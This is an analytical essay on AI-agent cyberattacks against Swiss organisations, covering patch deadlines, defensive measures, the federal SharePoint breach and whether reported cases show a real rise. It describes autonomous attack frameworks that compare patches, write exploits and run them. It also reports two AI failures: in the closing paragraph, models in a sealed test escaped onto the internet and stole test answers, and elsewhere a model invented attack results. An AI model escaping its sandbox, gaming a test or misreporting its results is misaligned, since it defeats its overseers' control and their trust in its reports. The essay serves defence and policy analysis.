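The same ability helps defenders. Anyone can download and run an open model, such as Switzerland's Apertus. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes how such models could help defend against faster and more autonomous attacks, while criminals could exploit the same capabilities.

A simple calculation shows why equal access need not produce an equal contest. Suppose a program contains many hidden flaws, its maker has found and fixed a share d of them, and an attacker then discovers k of the original flaws at random. The attacker has at least one that still works with a probability of about

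1 − dᵏ

Suppose that without AI, the maker finds half of the flaws and the attacker finds one. The attacker has a 50% chance of finding a flaw the maker missed. With AI, the maker finds 90% and the attacker finds ten. The chance that the maker missed at least one of those ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The maker has left only a fifth as many flaws as before but is slightly worse off, because the attacker needs just one of them. If the maker finds 99%, the chance drops to about 10%.

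The numbers are invented, and the assumption that attackers find flaws at random is probably too pessimistic. If attackers and software makers use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws first. A maker that searches its program before release could then remove most of the flaws an attacker with the same model would find. This does not help with old programs that nobody maintains, or protect customers who never install the fixes.

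So the premise that operators can find and close the weaknesses is too strong. They can close many that others have already found, and AI may help them find more, but they depend on software makers for the rest and can't know how many remain.

### Defences that work without knowing the flaw

Schütz could accept all of this and still defend his practical point. The NCSC's examples of weaknesses are default or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities. If most agents get in through these, exceptions such as zero-days matter less to a small company than a weak password it hasn't changed. Attackers also have little reason to use a valuable unknown flaw on a target they can enter through a known one.

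Operators can also make a flaw useless to attackers without identifying it. If only the joinery's own staff can reach the webmail login page, a stranger's agent can't exploit an error on that page, whether or not the error is known. An account with few rights limits what an intruder can do after getting in, and an alarm that reacts to unusual copying may work however the intruder got in. Several of the office's recommendations work this way.

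This reply is strong, and it supports a modest version of the argument, that AI agents mostly rely on weaknesses operators can close and that operators can reduce the damage from many of the others. "Mostly" rests on general experience with such tools, because the office gave examples rather than a count of how the Swiss attackers got in. The reply doesn't show that a careful operator is safe from break-ins. Restricting access doesn't help much against an intruder who arrives through a trusted supplier, and a university that wants applications from strangers can't hide its application form from them.

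### Who has to close the gaps

Schütz's sentence means that if an agent got in, there was a vulnerability, but it doesn't follow that the victims are to blame for leaving one open. Removing the weakness, the tool or the attacker would have prevented these intrusions, and only the attacker intended harm.

Operators' responsibility to the people whose data they hold depends on what they could reasonably have done. A cantonal authority that keeps a default password on an internet-facing server has little excuse. It could hardly have prevented a zero-day, but it can be held responsible for having put ten years of personnel files on the affected server. A company's size also affects what it can do. A bank can employ people to look for flaws, but the joinery has to rely on its IT provider and on whoever wrote the webmail program. The AFM expects small and medium-sized companies with less advanced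 security or older systems to be relatively more vulnerable.

With one change, a software maker can often fix a problem that thousands of operators would otherwise have to fix separately. If the webmail program refused to start until the customer had chosen a new password, no customer could leave the default in place. AI also makes it harder for makers to say they didn't know about a flaw. Once anyone can rent a model that finds a certain kind of error in an afternoon, a maker that sells the program without running such a check has chosen not to look for that error. The 90 days that the Swiss office normally allows for fixing a flaw reported by outsiders may be too long if an attacker's agent can find the same flaw in the meantime.

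A free attack tool can endanger small companies without adding a flaw to their systems. Many of them were safe in practice because breaking in was not worth a skilled person's time, and the tool now does that work. Schütz's argument is especially convenient for developers of such tools, because a tool that only exploits existing weaknesses seems to create no danger of its own. ARTEX's developer wrote in October that the program was for learning and authorised testing, and denied any part in the attacks attributed to it, according to YAC News. The developer may well have had honest intentions, but developers can't control every copy of an open-source program. Before publishing it, they can decide whether its agents must ask for approval before exploiting a flaw. Requiring approval would also have helped in the Australian case, where the person using the agent had not asked it to hack anything.

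## Can organisations install critical updates within 24 hours, and what would that prevent?

The Swiss NCSC advises companies to install critical security updates for internet-facing systems as soon as possible, and "no later than 24 hours after release". This recommendation is one of six measures in the advisory of 24 November and is not legally binding.

The 24 hours start when the software's maker releases the update. A company that hears on Tuesday afternoon about an update released on Monday evening has only a few hours left. The NCSC set no deadline for less serious updates and did not define "critical". Many makers rate how serious the flaws they fix are, so a small company will probably follow the maker's rating.

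### Why a patch can start the attacks

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose the old version of the joinery's webmail program answered a certain request without checking whether the sender had logged in, and the new version checks. An attacker who compares the two versions can find the added check and work out which request the old version accepts without a login. The attacker then has to write that request and look for servers that have not been updated.

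Attackers were turning patches into working attacks long before language models existed, but AI can shorten the time this takes, and also the time it takes to find a particular victim. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that attackers can use AI to develop exploits within hours. The Swiss NCSC's advisory puts more emphasis on how quickly agents locate vulnerable systems and break into them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), is more cautious and says only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

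The NCSC did not explain why it chose 24 hours instead of 12 or 48. The number is best read as an approximate deadline, because nothing in the advisory suggests that the risk rises sharply after 24 hours.

### How fast attackers and defenders are

Attackers exploit some flaws within days of an update's release. Microsoft released its July 2026 updates on the 14th, including fixes for SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. By the 17th, CERT.at's *End-of-Day report* (2026), a news digest from Austria's computer emergency team, included an article about attacks on one of the SharePoint flaws. To exploit that flaw, an attacker first needed an account with the rights of a site owner.

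DFN-CERT (2026), the security team of Germany's research network, gives two other examples. Apple fixed a serious flaw in its operating systems on 12 February 2026, and five days later it was in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A flaw in the email software Zimbra became public in mid-November 2025, but CISA did not add it to the catalogue until 22 January 2026, almost ten weeks later. The first attacks must have come before CISA listed the flaws, possibly even before a fix existed.

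*Time-to-Exploit nur noch acht Tage*, an article of 28 November 2026 in the German trade magazine *manage it*, gives a broader figure in its title, putting the time to exploitation at "only eight days". The title does not give a sample or specify whether this is a mean or a median. If eight days is the median, attackers exploited half of the flaws sooner, and a company that always patches after a week would be too late for many of them. A mean of eight days could still include a large group of flaws that attackers used on the first day.

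Defenders are much slower. According to the email security company Paubox, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days.

The usual delay is probably longer than 43 days. If organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws, more than half remained open, so the median can hardly cover all of them and presumably covers only those that were fixed. On the other hand, "fully" may mean that every device was updated. A company that updated its web server on the first day and its last laptop on the 43rd would then be recorded as taking 43 days, although it had followed the Swiss advice.

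Internet-facing servers are often out of date too. German federal authorities estimate that 40% of the Zimbra installations in Germany are outdated, according to DFN-CERT. Zimbra is the kind of program the joinery uses for its webmail.

### One patch and three companies

Suppose the maker of a webmail program releases a critical patch on Monday at 18:00. One company installs it after one day, another after seven days and a third after thirty. The first company's advantage depends on when the attacks begin.

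To put numbers on this, assume that once attacks have begun, an attacker has a 10% chance each day of breaking into any given unpatched server. After t days of exposure, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.9ᵗ

The table gives each company's exposure and the resulting chance of a break-in. In the last row, the flaw is a zero-day that attackers started using five days before the patch came out.

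| Attacks begin | Patched after 1 day | Patched after 7 days | Patched after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours after the patch | 12 hours, 5% | 6.5 days, 50% | 29.5 days, 96% |
| 3 days after the patch | None, 0% | 4 days, 34% | 27 days, 94% |
| 2 weeks after the patch | None, 0% | None, 0% | 16 days, 81% |
| 5 days before the patch | 6 days, 47% | 12 days, 72% | 35 days, 97% |

Patching within a day instead of a week makes a company no safer if attackers need two weeks to exploit a flaw, but if they need 12 hours, it cuts the chance of a break-in from 50% to 5%. The case for a 24-hour limit therefore depends heavily on whether attackers now need hours or weeks, and the SharePoint and Zimbra examples show that both still happen.

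The zero-day row is probably too pessimistic. Few attackers may know about the flaw before a patch comes out, so the daily risk in those first five days should be lower than 10%. It is likely to rise once other attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Fast patching still helps because it keeps out these later attackers, but it can't undo a break-in that happened before the patch came out.

AI agents could also raise the daily risk by searching more of the internet in the same time. If the risk were 50% a day instead of 10%, the company in the first row that waits a week would have a 99% chance of a break-in, almost the same as the company that waits a month. The company that patches within a day would have a 29% chance. It could avoid this risk by disconnecting the server on Monday evening and reconnecting it after the update.

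### What makes 24 hours difficult

The joinery has no IT staff, so its IT provider installs the updates. If the provider looks after 40 such companies and needs half an hour for each, installing Monday evening's patch takes 20 hours. One technician can't finish that by Tuesday evening without working through the night. The British business association Greater Birmingham Chambers (2026) describes this pressure on mid-sized firms and their IT providers, many of which still need 14 days to deal with a vulnerability.

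Weekends are a problem too. If a company works from 8:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, the 24-hour deadline for any update released between Friday at 17:00 and Sunday at 8:00 passes before anyone returns to work. That period is 39 of the week's 168 hours, or 23%. The share of updates released in it is probably lower, because makers usually prefer to release them on working days, but they may release urgent fixes at the weekend.

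The number of updates is also growing. On 1 May 2026, Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of updates for flaws that people find with AI, according to SQ Magazine (2026). A team that can install one urgent patch in a day may not be able to install six in the same week.

#### Testing and faulty updates

Many organisations test an update on a spare system before installing it on the real one, because a faulty update can stop a service as completely as an attack can. *Falsches Update könnte riesigen IT-Ausfall auslösen* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports a warning that a defective security patch could cause large IT outages in 2027. Faster attacks push companies to test less, which makes such an outage more likely.

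A company can weigh the two risks against each other. Skipping the test is worthwhile if

P(break-in during the test) × cost of a break-in > P(faulty update) × cost of an outage

Suppose that 2% of updates break the joinery's webmail, each outage costs CHF 2,000, and a break-in costs CHF 50,000. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of CHF 40 per update, so testing is worth the delay only if the chance of a break-in during the test is below 0.08%. With attacks already under way, the chance would be higher than that even if the test took only a few hours. The calculation also overstates the benefit of testing, because it assumes that testing would catch every faulty update.

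The opposite can be true of plant equipment. If an update stops the controllers at a pumping station, the outage may do far more harm than a morning without email, and the operator may be unable to switch the station off until planned maintenance. A controller that can't be reached from the internet is also much less likely to be attacked that week. The NCSC's 24-hour advice covers only internet-facing systems, so it does not apply to such a controller. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that Britain's NCSC wants organisations to update by default but also makes exceptions for safety-critical systems.

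#### Automatic updates and temporary isolation

Automatic updates remove most of the staffing problem. The joinery's server could install the patch on Monday night, and the IT provider would only have to deal with the few customers whose update failed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatic updates for internet-facing services if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or the organisation can easily reverse the update. To reverse one, the joinery would need a recent copy of the server and someone who knows how to restore it.

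Microsoft argued in a marketing article for an automatic update service that AI had made the usual practice of delaying updates obsolete (discussed by the German consultancy Secorvo, 2026). Microsoft profits if customers agree, but the Australian authorities, who sell no such service, give similar advice.

In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate also asks boards to accept more short outages and the occasional bad patch. This is useful because administrators have good reason to wait if they expect blame for every interruption but none for installing a patch three weeks late, and a board's decision to accept interruptions changes that incentive.

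If an organisation can't install an update within a day, it can isolate the system until it can. A canton might close a web application to outsiders over the weekend, or allow access only from its own network. This is less convenient, but it stops strangers from sending the dangerous request. It works badly for a service that the public needs at all hours, such as an emergency information page.

Exposing fewer systems to the internet helps even before a patch comes out. A canton that takes 240 of its 300 internet-facing programs off the public internet has 60 left to update urgently. Organisations can also rent software that the provider runs and updates, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested in April. They then depend on how quickly the provider patches, which they may be unable to check.

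Installing critical updates within 24 hours is realistic for a company with a few exposed systems, automatic updates and a way to disconnect a server at short notice. An organisation with hundreds of exposed programs, including several that no current employee understands, will need months of preparation to reach that goal. The median of 43 days suggests that many organisations are closer to the second case.

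### Deadlines in other countries

Foreign authorities have set limits too, but they apply them in different circumstances.

| Authority | When the limit applies | Time limit | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss NCSC | Critical update for an internet-facing system | 24 hours from release | Nobody, it is advice |
| CISA, United States | Flaw that meets all four of the directive's risk criteria | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Federal civilian agencies |
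| Australian Signals Directorate | Flaw that the maker rates as critical | 48 hours to patch or otherwise reduce the risk | Organisations that adopt its Essential Eight framework |
| Britain's NCSC | Critical flaw that attackers are already using | Immediately | Nobody, it is advice |

The US rule comes from a directive that CISA issued on 10 June 2026. The four criteria are whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it could do. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days, according to CyberScoop, and they get more time for less dangerous ones. Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reminded providers that the deadlines are maximum periods and that providers should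 act much faster.

The law firm Wiley called a three-day limit "extremely aggressive" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* and pointed out that it assumes a patch or another remedy already exists. The Swiss period of 24 hours is a third as long, but companies face no legal consequence for missing it.

The two deadlines also start from different events. If both rules had existed when the Zimbra flaw became public in mid-November 2025, and a patch had come out at the same time, the Swiss deadline would have passed the next day. The three-day US deadline for the most dangerous flaws could not have started before CISA listed the flaw on 22 January. A US agency that used the full three days could have left its server vulnerable for more than two months. The Swiss rule protects better against the first attackers, but it also makes companies rush to patch many flaws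 that nobody will ever exploit.

Australia's 48-hour limit dates from November 2023. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) explains that it tightened the limit after assessing how long attackers take on average to exploit a flaw. The directorate's *Patching applications and operating systems* (2025) normally allows a month for servers that are not internet-facing, but only 48 hours in high-threat environments if the maker rates the flaw as critical or a working exploit exists. The directorate plans to retire the Essential Eight framework within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. In its newer advice on AI, the directorate sets no limit in hours and tells organisations to adopt a "patch every day" mentality.

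Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) found in June 2026 that AI was shifting the balance in favour of attackers, according to Fame Systems' *AI Is Making Cyberattacks Faster and Cheaper* (2026). That finding describes the threat but includes no deadline that a company could compare with the Swiss one.

#### Should companies patch everything or only the worst flaws?

US and Australian officials disagree about less serious flaws. CISA wants agencies to fix dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. Paubox reports that CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws fell under the three-day limit, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 open flaws would have 100 urgent ones, which a team can plausibly handle.

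The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to quickly patch flaws of every severity in internet-facing services, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. It also doubts that anyone will be able to rate new flaws as fast as people now find them.

The Australian argument is stronger for small organisations. The joinery has one exposed server, and installing every update automatically takes less effort than reading about each one and deciding whether to install it. A canton with several hundred programs can't treat every update as urgent without neglecting some, so it needs an order of priority like the American one. The Swiss NCSC's advice lies between the Australian and American positions, since it covers critical updates whether or not anyone has yet used the flaw.

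### The SharePoint breach at the federal IT office

A break-in at the Swiss government's IT office in July 2026 shows the limits of patching. The Federal Office of Information Technology, Systems and Telecommunication (BIT in German), which is separate from the NCSC, runs SharePoint servers in the federal government's data centres. The published accounts of the breach do not mention AI agents.

Microsoft released fixes for several SharePoint flaws on 14 July. The office said it "immediately started work" on installing them, according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Swiss government says SharePoint-linked data breach affected hundreds of accounts* (2026). On 28 July its specialists noticed unusual activity on the servers. They blocked access from the internet and patched the vulnerabilities the same day, according to The Record's *Swiss IT agency hacked, 200 accounts compromised, SharePoint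 vulns suspected*.

According to these two statements, the office finished the work up to 14 days after the fixes were released. It may have updated some servers early and others late, or it may have spent the time testing. The office only presumes that the attackers came in through these flaws, so a slow update is the likely but unconfirmed cause of the breach.

ITPro's *Swiss authorities urge calm amid fears over SharePoint credential leak* (2026) reports that three days after the discovery, the office found that the attackers had obtained the login details of about 200 accounts. The office then reset the passwords. Some of the accounts belonged to people, and others were technical accounts, which programs use to log in to each other. Until the reset, anyone with those passwords could have tried them elsewhere, even if the office had fully patched SharePoint. The office said it had found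 no sign that the attackers had taken other data.

Attackers elsewhere had used the same group of flaws to steal *machine keys*, the secret values a SharePoint server uses to sign the tokens that show a visitor has logged in. Someone who has copied the keys can forge a token, and the server will accept it even after the owner has installed every patch. CISA and other authorities therefore told organisations to replace the keys and restart the web server software in addition to patching. The Swiss office reported stolen login details, not stolen keys, but it reinstalled the affected servers as a precaution. Reinstalling is slower than patching, but it removes programs an intruder may have left behind.

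Whether the 24-hour rule would have prevented the breach depends on when the attackers first got in, and the office has not published that date. If they got in after 15 July, a prompt update would probably have kept them out. However, ITPro describes one of the suspected flaws as actively exploited, and if attackers were already using it against the office before 14 July, no patching deadline could have stopped them.

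An organisation that patches late should therefore assume that an attacker may already be in its systems. CISA's directive requires agencies to check for this in the most serious cases. The Swiss advisory is otherwise sensible but omits this step, so a company that installs the update on the tenth day may think the problem is over.

### The five other measures

Fast patching does not stop an agent that guesses a password. The NCSC's other recommendations address such attacks, each at a different point in an intrusion.

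#### Fewer systems on the internet

The NCSC advises companies to keep as few systems as possible on the public internet and to restrict access to those that remain. *Geo-blocking* blocks connections from certain countries. An *allow list* permits only connections from addresses the company has approved.

Geo-blocking and an allow list can both stop an agent that scans the whole internet for easy targets, and they work against zero-days as well as known flaws. Geo-blocking is weaker because an attacker can rent a server in Switzerland or send the traffic through a Swiss household's connection. An allow list is harder to get around but awkward for the joinery, whose staff log in from building sites over mobile networks with changing IP addresses. They could connect through a remote-access gateway first, but the gateway is then an internet-facing system and needs its own updates within 24 hours.

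#### A second proof of identity

The NCSC wants companies to protect every internal service that staff can reach over the internet with passkeys or *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity. This stops agents that rely on default, guessed or stolen passwords, and such attacks are among the easiest to automate.

The advisory asks companies to require a second proof at login "consistently and without exception". An agent can try every login page, including an old one that still accepts a password alone and that a human attacker might overlook. Exceptions are hard to avoid because programs use some accounts, such as the technical accounts in the SharePoint breach, and a program can't read a code from a phone. A second proof also doesn't help if a flaw in the webmail program lets an attacker skip the login, so in that case the joinery still needs the patch.

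#### Fewer rights for each account

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the rights needed for the job. If the joinery's webmail program runs under an account that can read only the mail folders, an agent that takes over the program can steal email but can't open the financial records or delete the backups. This makes it much harder for attackers who get into one machine to take over the whole network.

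Under the Australian guidance, organisations should also separate each internet-facing service from the others and from the office network. The Swiss guidance does not mention this measure by name. An intruder on the web server then has no direct path to the payroll computer, even with a stolen administrator password.

#### Alarms for unusual behaviour

The NCSC also recommends that companies watch for abnormal behaviour, including unusual amounts of data. This can catch an intruder who uses a valid password or got in before the patch was installed. In Lugano, such monitoring could have detected the simultaneous access to all the files.

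The alarm has to lead to action quickly. If an agent copies everything in four minutes at 3:00 and an employee reads the warning at 8:00, the company learns about the theft too late to prevent it. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore suggests automatic responses that managers approve in advance, that affect only a small part of the system and that staff can reverse. For example, the server could lock any account that downloads more than 500 documents in a minute. Employees making legitimate backups would occasionally trigger the lock and have to phone someone.

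#### Regular penetration tests

A penetration test can find forgotten servers, default passwords and updates that failed to install before an attacker does. It helps against the same attacks as the other measures by showing where the company has not carried them out properly. But it can't find flaws that become public after the test.

Between tests, a company can at least keep track of what it has online. The Australian directorate advises organisations to identify all their internet-facing services every day and to remove or replace any that their makers no longer support. The Swiss list does not mention unsupported software, and its patching deadline does not help when a product will get no more patches. If the joinery had an unsupported webmail program, replacing it would be more urgent than installing other updates within 24 hours instead of 48.

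## Do the Swiss cases show a change in the threat?

The NCSC wrote in its 24 November advisory that the first cases "represent a shift in the cyber threat landscape". It expects attacks to become faster, more frequent and more successful. Eight days later, Netzwoche reported that Schütz did not expect a great "apocalypse" of attacks, although their pace and intensity were increasing.

These statements are compatible, because a steady rise in break-ins at badly maintained servers would be a shift, though not a catastrophe. But Schütz's later statement, as reported, is milder and does not mention a higher success rate. By then, seven of the ten known attacks on institutions had failed.

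Claims about speed, frequency and success need separate evidence, because a fast attack can still fail. The evidence is good on speed, weaker on frequency and poor on success. Nearly all of it comes from outside Switzerland.

### From one espionage campaign to a free download

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.

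Security researchers criticised the report because it contained no technical indicators that others could check, and some doubted that the AI had worked as independently as the report claimed. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If an agent sends 5,000 requests and a person decides which company to attack and which files to take, the agent has done nearly all the work measured by requests but much less measured by decisions. Anthropic also wrote that the model had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

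A year later, attackers no longer needed to build such a system. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, various attackers had used ARTEX in campaigns worldwide since at least August. Their targets included financial companies, governments, hospitals, law firms, and energy, defence and telecoms companies. Most of the methods were familiar. The agents exploited flaws in internet-facing programs, used weak or leaked passwords, and reached some victims through their suppliers. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

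The FBI followed this with a public announcement on 5 December. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the announcement extended the warning from ARTEX to all similar frameworks.

Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, its incident-response business, had already seen attackers use several of them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and some software that attackers had built themselves. The analysts also found an exposed server with a framework called exploit_agent, which compared web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an attack and ran it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a human taking part. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

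SRF's *Zwei KI-Modelle starten Cyberangriff* reported in July 2026 that, according to the Swiss office, attackers in Switzerland were using AI mainly for fraud. The November cases were therefore a new kind of attack for Switzerland, at least among those the office knew about. The method already existed, and the biggest change since 2025 is probably that many more people can now use it.

### Are the attacks faster?

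The FBI's example of intrusions that took under three hours is one of several reports of fast attacks. According to CyberInsider, Google described a criminal who used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. In a May 2026 case that SRF also mentions, an AI continued on its own after a break-in and emptied a database in two minutes.

These are probably some of the fastest cases, because slow intrusions are less likely to prompt warnings. None of these sources gives a typical time. The two-minute theft is less remarkable than it sounds, because a person with a prepared script could copy a database just as quickly. Agents probably save more time between such steps, when a person would otherwise have to read the results and decide what to try next.

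AI agents can also work on many targets at once. Suppose a person needs a full working day to attack one company, while an agent needs three hours. One agent running around the clock could attack eight companies a day, and 20 running in parallel could attack 160.

According to Markovic, Google's analysts wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that speed and scale are the new problem. This agrees with the Swiss office's assessment that AI speeds up common methods. But the office has not published how long any of the Swiss attacks took, so the Swiss cases add no evidence on speed.

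### Are they more frequent?

Attacks with AI agents have almost certainly become more frequent worldwide. ARTEX consoles have spread quickly since August. Researchers and testers run many of them, but the number of criminals using them must also have grown unless their share of users has fallen rapidly.

A single group can also attack many organisations in a short time. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) describes how a group with links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries, including foreign ministries in Europe. The campaign began on 17 October and the security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 October, so the group attacked these organisations in at most 12 days.

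However, AI-agent attacks can increase without the total number of attacks increasing. If a criminal who used to attack ten companies a month with ordinary scanners now attacks the same ten with ARTEX, the monthly count of AI-agent attacks rises by ten while the total stays the same. The parallel work described above makes it likely that many attackers will choose more targets, but nobody has published a count showing how many more. The FBI's December announcement did not give the number of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup.

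Google's figures on software flaws are sometimes a useful substitute. New disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and attackers used 22 zero-days in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, according to Markovic. The increase is large, but it is in the number of different flaws attackers exploited, and one flaw can lead to a single break-in or to thousands. The figures also do not separate flaws attackers found with AI from those they found without it.

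### Are they more successful?

The Swiss advisory predicts more successful attacks and also describes a higher success rate, but the number of successful attacks can rise even if the success rate falls. If attackers make 100 attempts and 20% succeed, they break into 20 organisations. If AI lets them make 1,000 attempts and only 5% succeed, they break into 50.

The known campaigns do not suggest a high success rate. In the campaign against more than 200 organisations, the attackers installed a *backdoor*, a hidden way to get back in, at about nine of them, or roughly 4%. They may have got into others without installing one, so 4% is a minimum. Unit 42 found the session records of a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent, according to Cyber Florida's *Florida Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Intelligence*, did not get into any system by itself. Google's analysts also see large numbers of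 non-working attack programs written by language models.

Even official statements can make attempts look like successes. The FBI's notice of 13 November described an attack through a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version of the notice in which the attack had resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts, which may have failed.

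There is still a good argument that the success rate is higher when measured per organisation rather than per attempt. The FBI found that ARTEX is good at finding systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services. Suppose each such system has a 2% chance of containing a usable flaw. A person with time to examine three has a 6% chance of finding a flaw (1 − 0.98³). An agent that examines 60 has a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰), even if it is no better than the person at attacking any one system. Lugano's online forms server is the kind of system that a hurried intruder might have skipped.

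But examining 60 systems creates a lot of traffic. According to Google's analysts, the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to catch. The FBI describes agents that tried to reach an organisation's central servers until its security software blocked them. An organisation may therefore do better against an agent than against a patient human if it watches its alarms, and will probably do worse if it doesn't. The Swiss figures are too few and too selective to show whether the threat has changed.

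### The Swiss count in proportion

The office receives far more reports about ordinary fraud and hacking than about AI agents.

| Period | Voluntary reports | Mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 36,000 | The duty began on 1 April |
| Second half of 2025 | 29,006 | 145 |
| First half of 2026 | 27,128 | 200 |

The figures for the last two periods come from the NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2025/2* (2026) and *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026). The figure for the first half of 2025, roughly 36,000, is an estimate. It was calculated by subtracting the second-half figure from the total of about 65,000 voluntary reports for 2025 given in the NCSC's annual report (2026).

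Twelve AI-agent notifications equal about 0.04% of all reports in the latest half-year. This share understates their importance, because a fake phone call from "the police" counts as one report, just as a break-in at a cantonal authority does, and fraud made up 52% of all reports in the second half of 2025.

Mandatory reports are a fairer comparison. The twelve reports equal only 6% of the 200 received in the latest half-year, but the office received them in about two and a half weeks. At that pace it would receive about 125 in six months, a large addition to the 200, and about 31 of those would be hostile attacks known to have succeeded. But the pace may not last, particularly if operators were reporting attacks they had found by searching old logs.

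Mandatory reports rose by 38% between the last two half-years, before the office confirmed any attack with AI agents. Inside IT's *Cyber-Meldepflicht beschert dem Bacs Mehrarbeit* (2026) reported that ransomware cases stayed level over the same period. Ransomware is hard to overlook because it locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the steady number suggests that the threat had not grown for every type of attack. Reports may have risen simply because operators had become more used to the reporting duty, which had been enforceable with fines since October 2025.

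The figures also fluctuate for reasons other than AI. Operators sent 164 reports in the first six months of the reporting duty, from April to September 2025, according to the NCSC's *Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures* (2025). They sent fewer in the second half of that year.

SRF noted in July that the public administration already sent the office more reports than any other sector. The count of six attacks on cantonal authorities may therefore reflect unusually good reporting by the cantons, though they may also be an unusually attractive target for AI agents.

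### More attacks or better recognition?

The number of recorded Swiss cases could have risen from zero to twelve because attackers began using AI agents in Switzerland, or because organisations learned to recognise such attacks. The order of events fits both explanations.

| 2026 | Known attacks | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| August | Attackers use ARTEX abroad | Taiwan confirms an attack with AI agents |
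| October | The campaign against more than 200 organisations begins on the 17th | CrowdStrike and Google describe such attacks on the 29th and 30th |
| 1 to 17 November | Data theft in Lugano, which the university blames on AI agents | The FBI and Cisco Talos publish on the 13th, Google again on the 16th |
| 18 to 24 November | Unknown, because the office has published no attack dates | The Swiss office announces its first reports on the 24th |

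The FBI's notice contained technical indicators that any organisation could search for, and Cisco Talos published its advisory on the same day. The Swiss office announced its first cases 11 days later. An administrator who saw strange requests in September would probably have taken them for a scan. By late November, administrators had a name for such requests, indicators to check for and a reason to report them to the Swiss office.

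The number of reports depends on several factors at once:

reports = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as AI × share reported

An invented example shows how both explanations can be right. Suppose there were 50 attacks in September, and victims noticed 20% of them, recognised AI in 10% of those and reported half of the recognised cases. The office would receive an average of 0.5 reports. If there were 100 attacks in November and victims recognised AI in 60% of those they noticed, with the other rates unchanged, the office would receive six. Reports would rise twelvefold while attacks only doubled, so the growth in reports would be a bad measure of the growth in attacks.

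Better recognition is unlikely to be the full explanation. ARTEX became public only in July 2026 and spread mostly from October, so there was much less ARTEX activity to overlook in the summer. The Lugano attack also seems to have been recent. The data was stolen in November, and staff noticed because the form system stopped working properly, rather than because they had searched for an indicator. News about AI agents may still have influenced how the university explained the breach.

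Attacks are still hard to recognise reliably. The Hacker News describes agents that replace a blocked internet address within minutes, and warns that published lists of indicators go out of date almost immediately. An operator that searched its logs for the FBI's addresses could easily miss an attack from a newer copy of ARTEX. The true number of Swiss attacks is therefore probably higher than twelve, whichever explanation accounts for more of the increase.

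#### Data that could separate the two

The office could do much to answer this question by publishing when the attacks happened, not only when it learned of them. Critical infrastructure operators could search their logs from every month since the spring for the same indicators. If the matches begin in November, attacks have increased. If they are spread evenly from August onwards, the office has mostly discovered attacks that were already happening. The months before July would help check the method. ARTEX was not yet public then, so most matches with its indicators would be false alarms, and a high number of them would cast doubt on the later matches too.

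Deleted logs would bias this test. If an organisation keeps its logs for only 30 days, it can find attacks from November but not from August, and the result would look like a sudden increase.

The total number of mandatory reports for November would also help. At the pace of the first half of 2026, the office would expect about 19 in two and a half weeks. If it received 31, the twelve AI cases came on top of the usual number. If reports arrived independently, random variation would produce 31 or more less than 1% of the time. If the office received about 19, operators had probably begun to use a new label for attacks they would have reported anyway. Even a rise would not prove that there were more attacks, because operators may also have started to report failed attempts.

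Decoy systems avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's decision to report. If the same decoys had been running since the summer with the same tests for AI, an increase in visits from agents would reflect a real increase in activity. It would also help to know how many operators searched their logs. Twelve notifications would suggest that such attacks are common if 20 operators had searched, but still fairly rare if 2,000 had.

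### Attackers who use agents and agents that go too far

In all of these explanations, a person decided to attack somebody, but an AI agent can also break into a system that nobody told it to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI switched off safeguards on two of its models and asked them to demonstrate their hacking skills in a sealed-off test. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to the test. According to SRF, no human chose that break-in.

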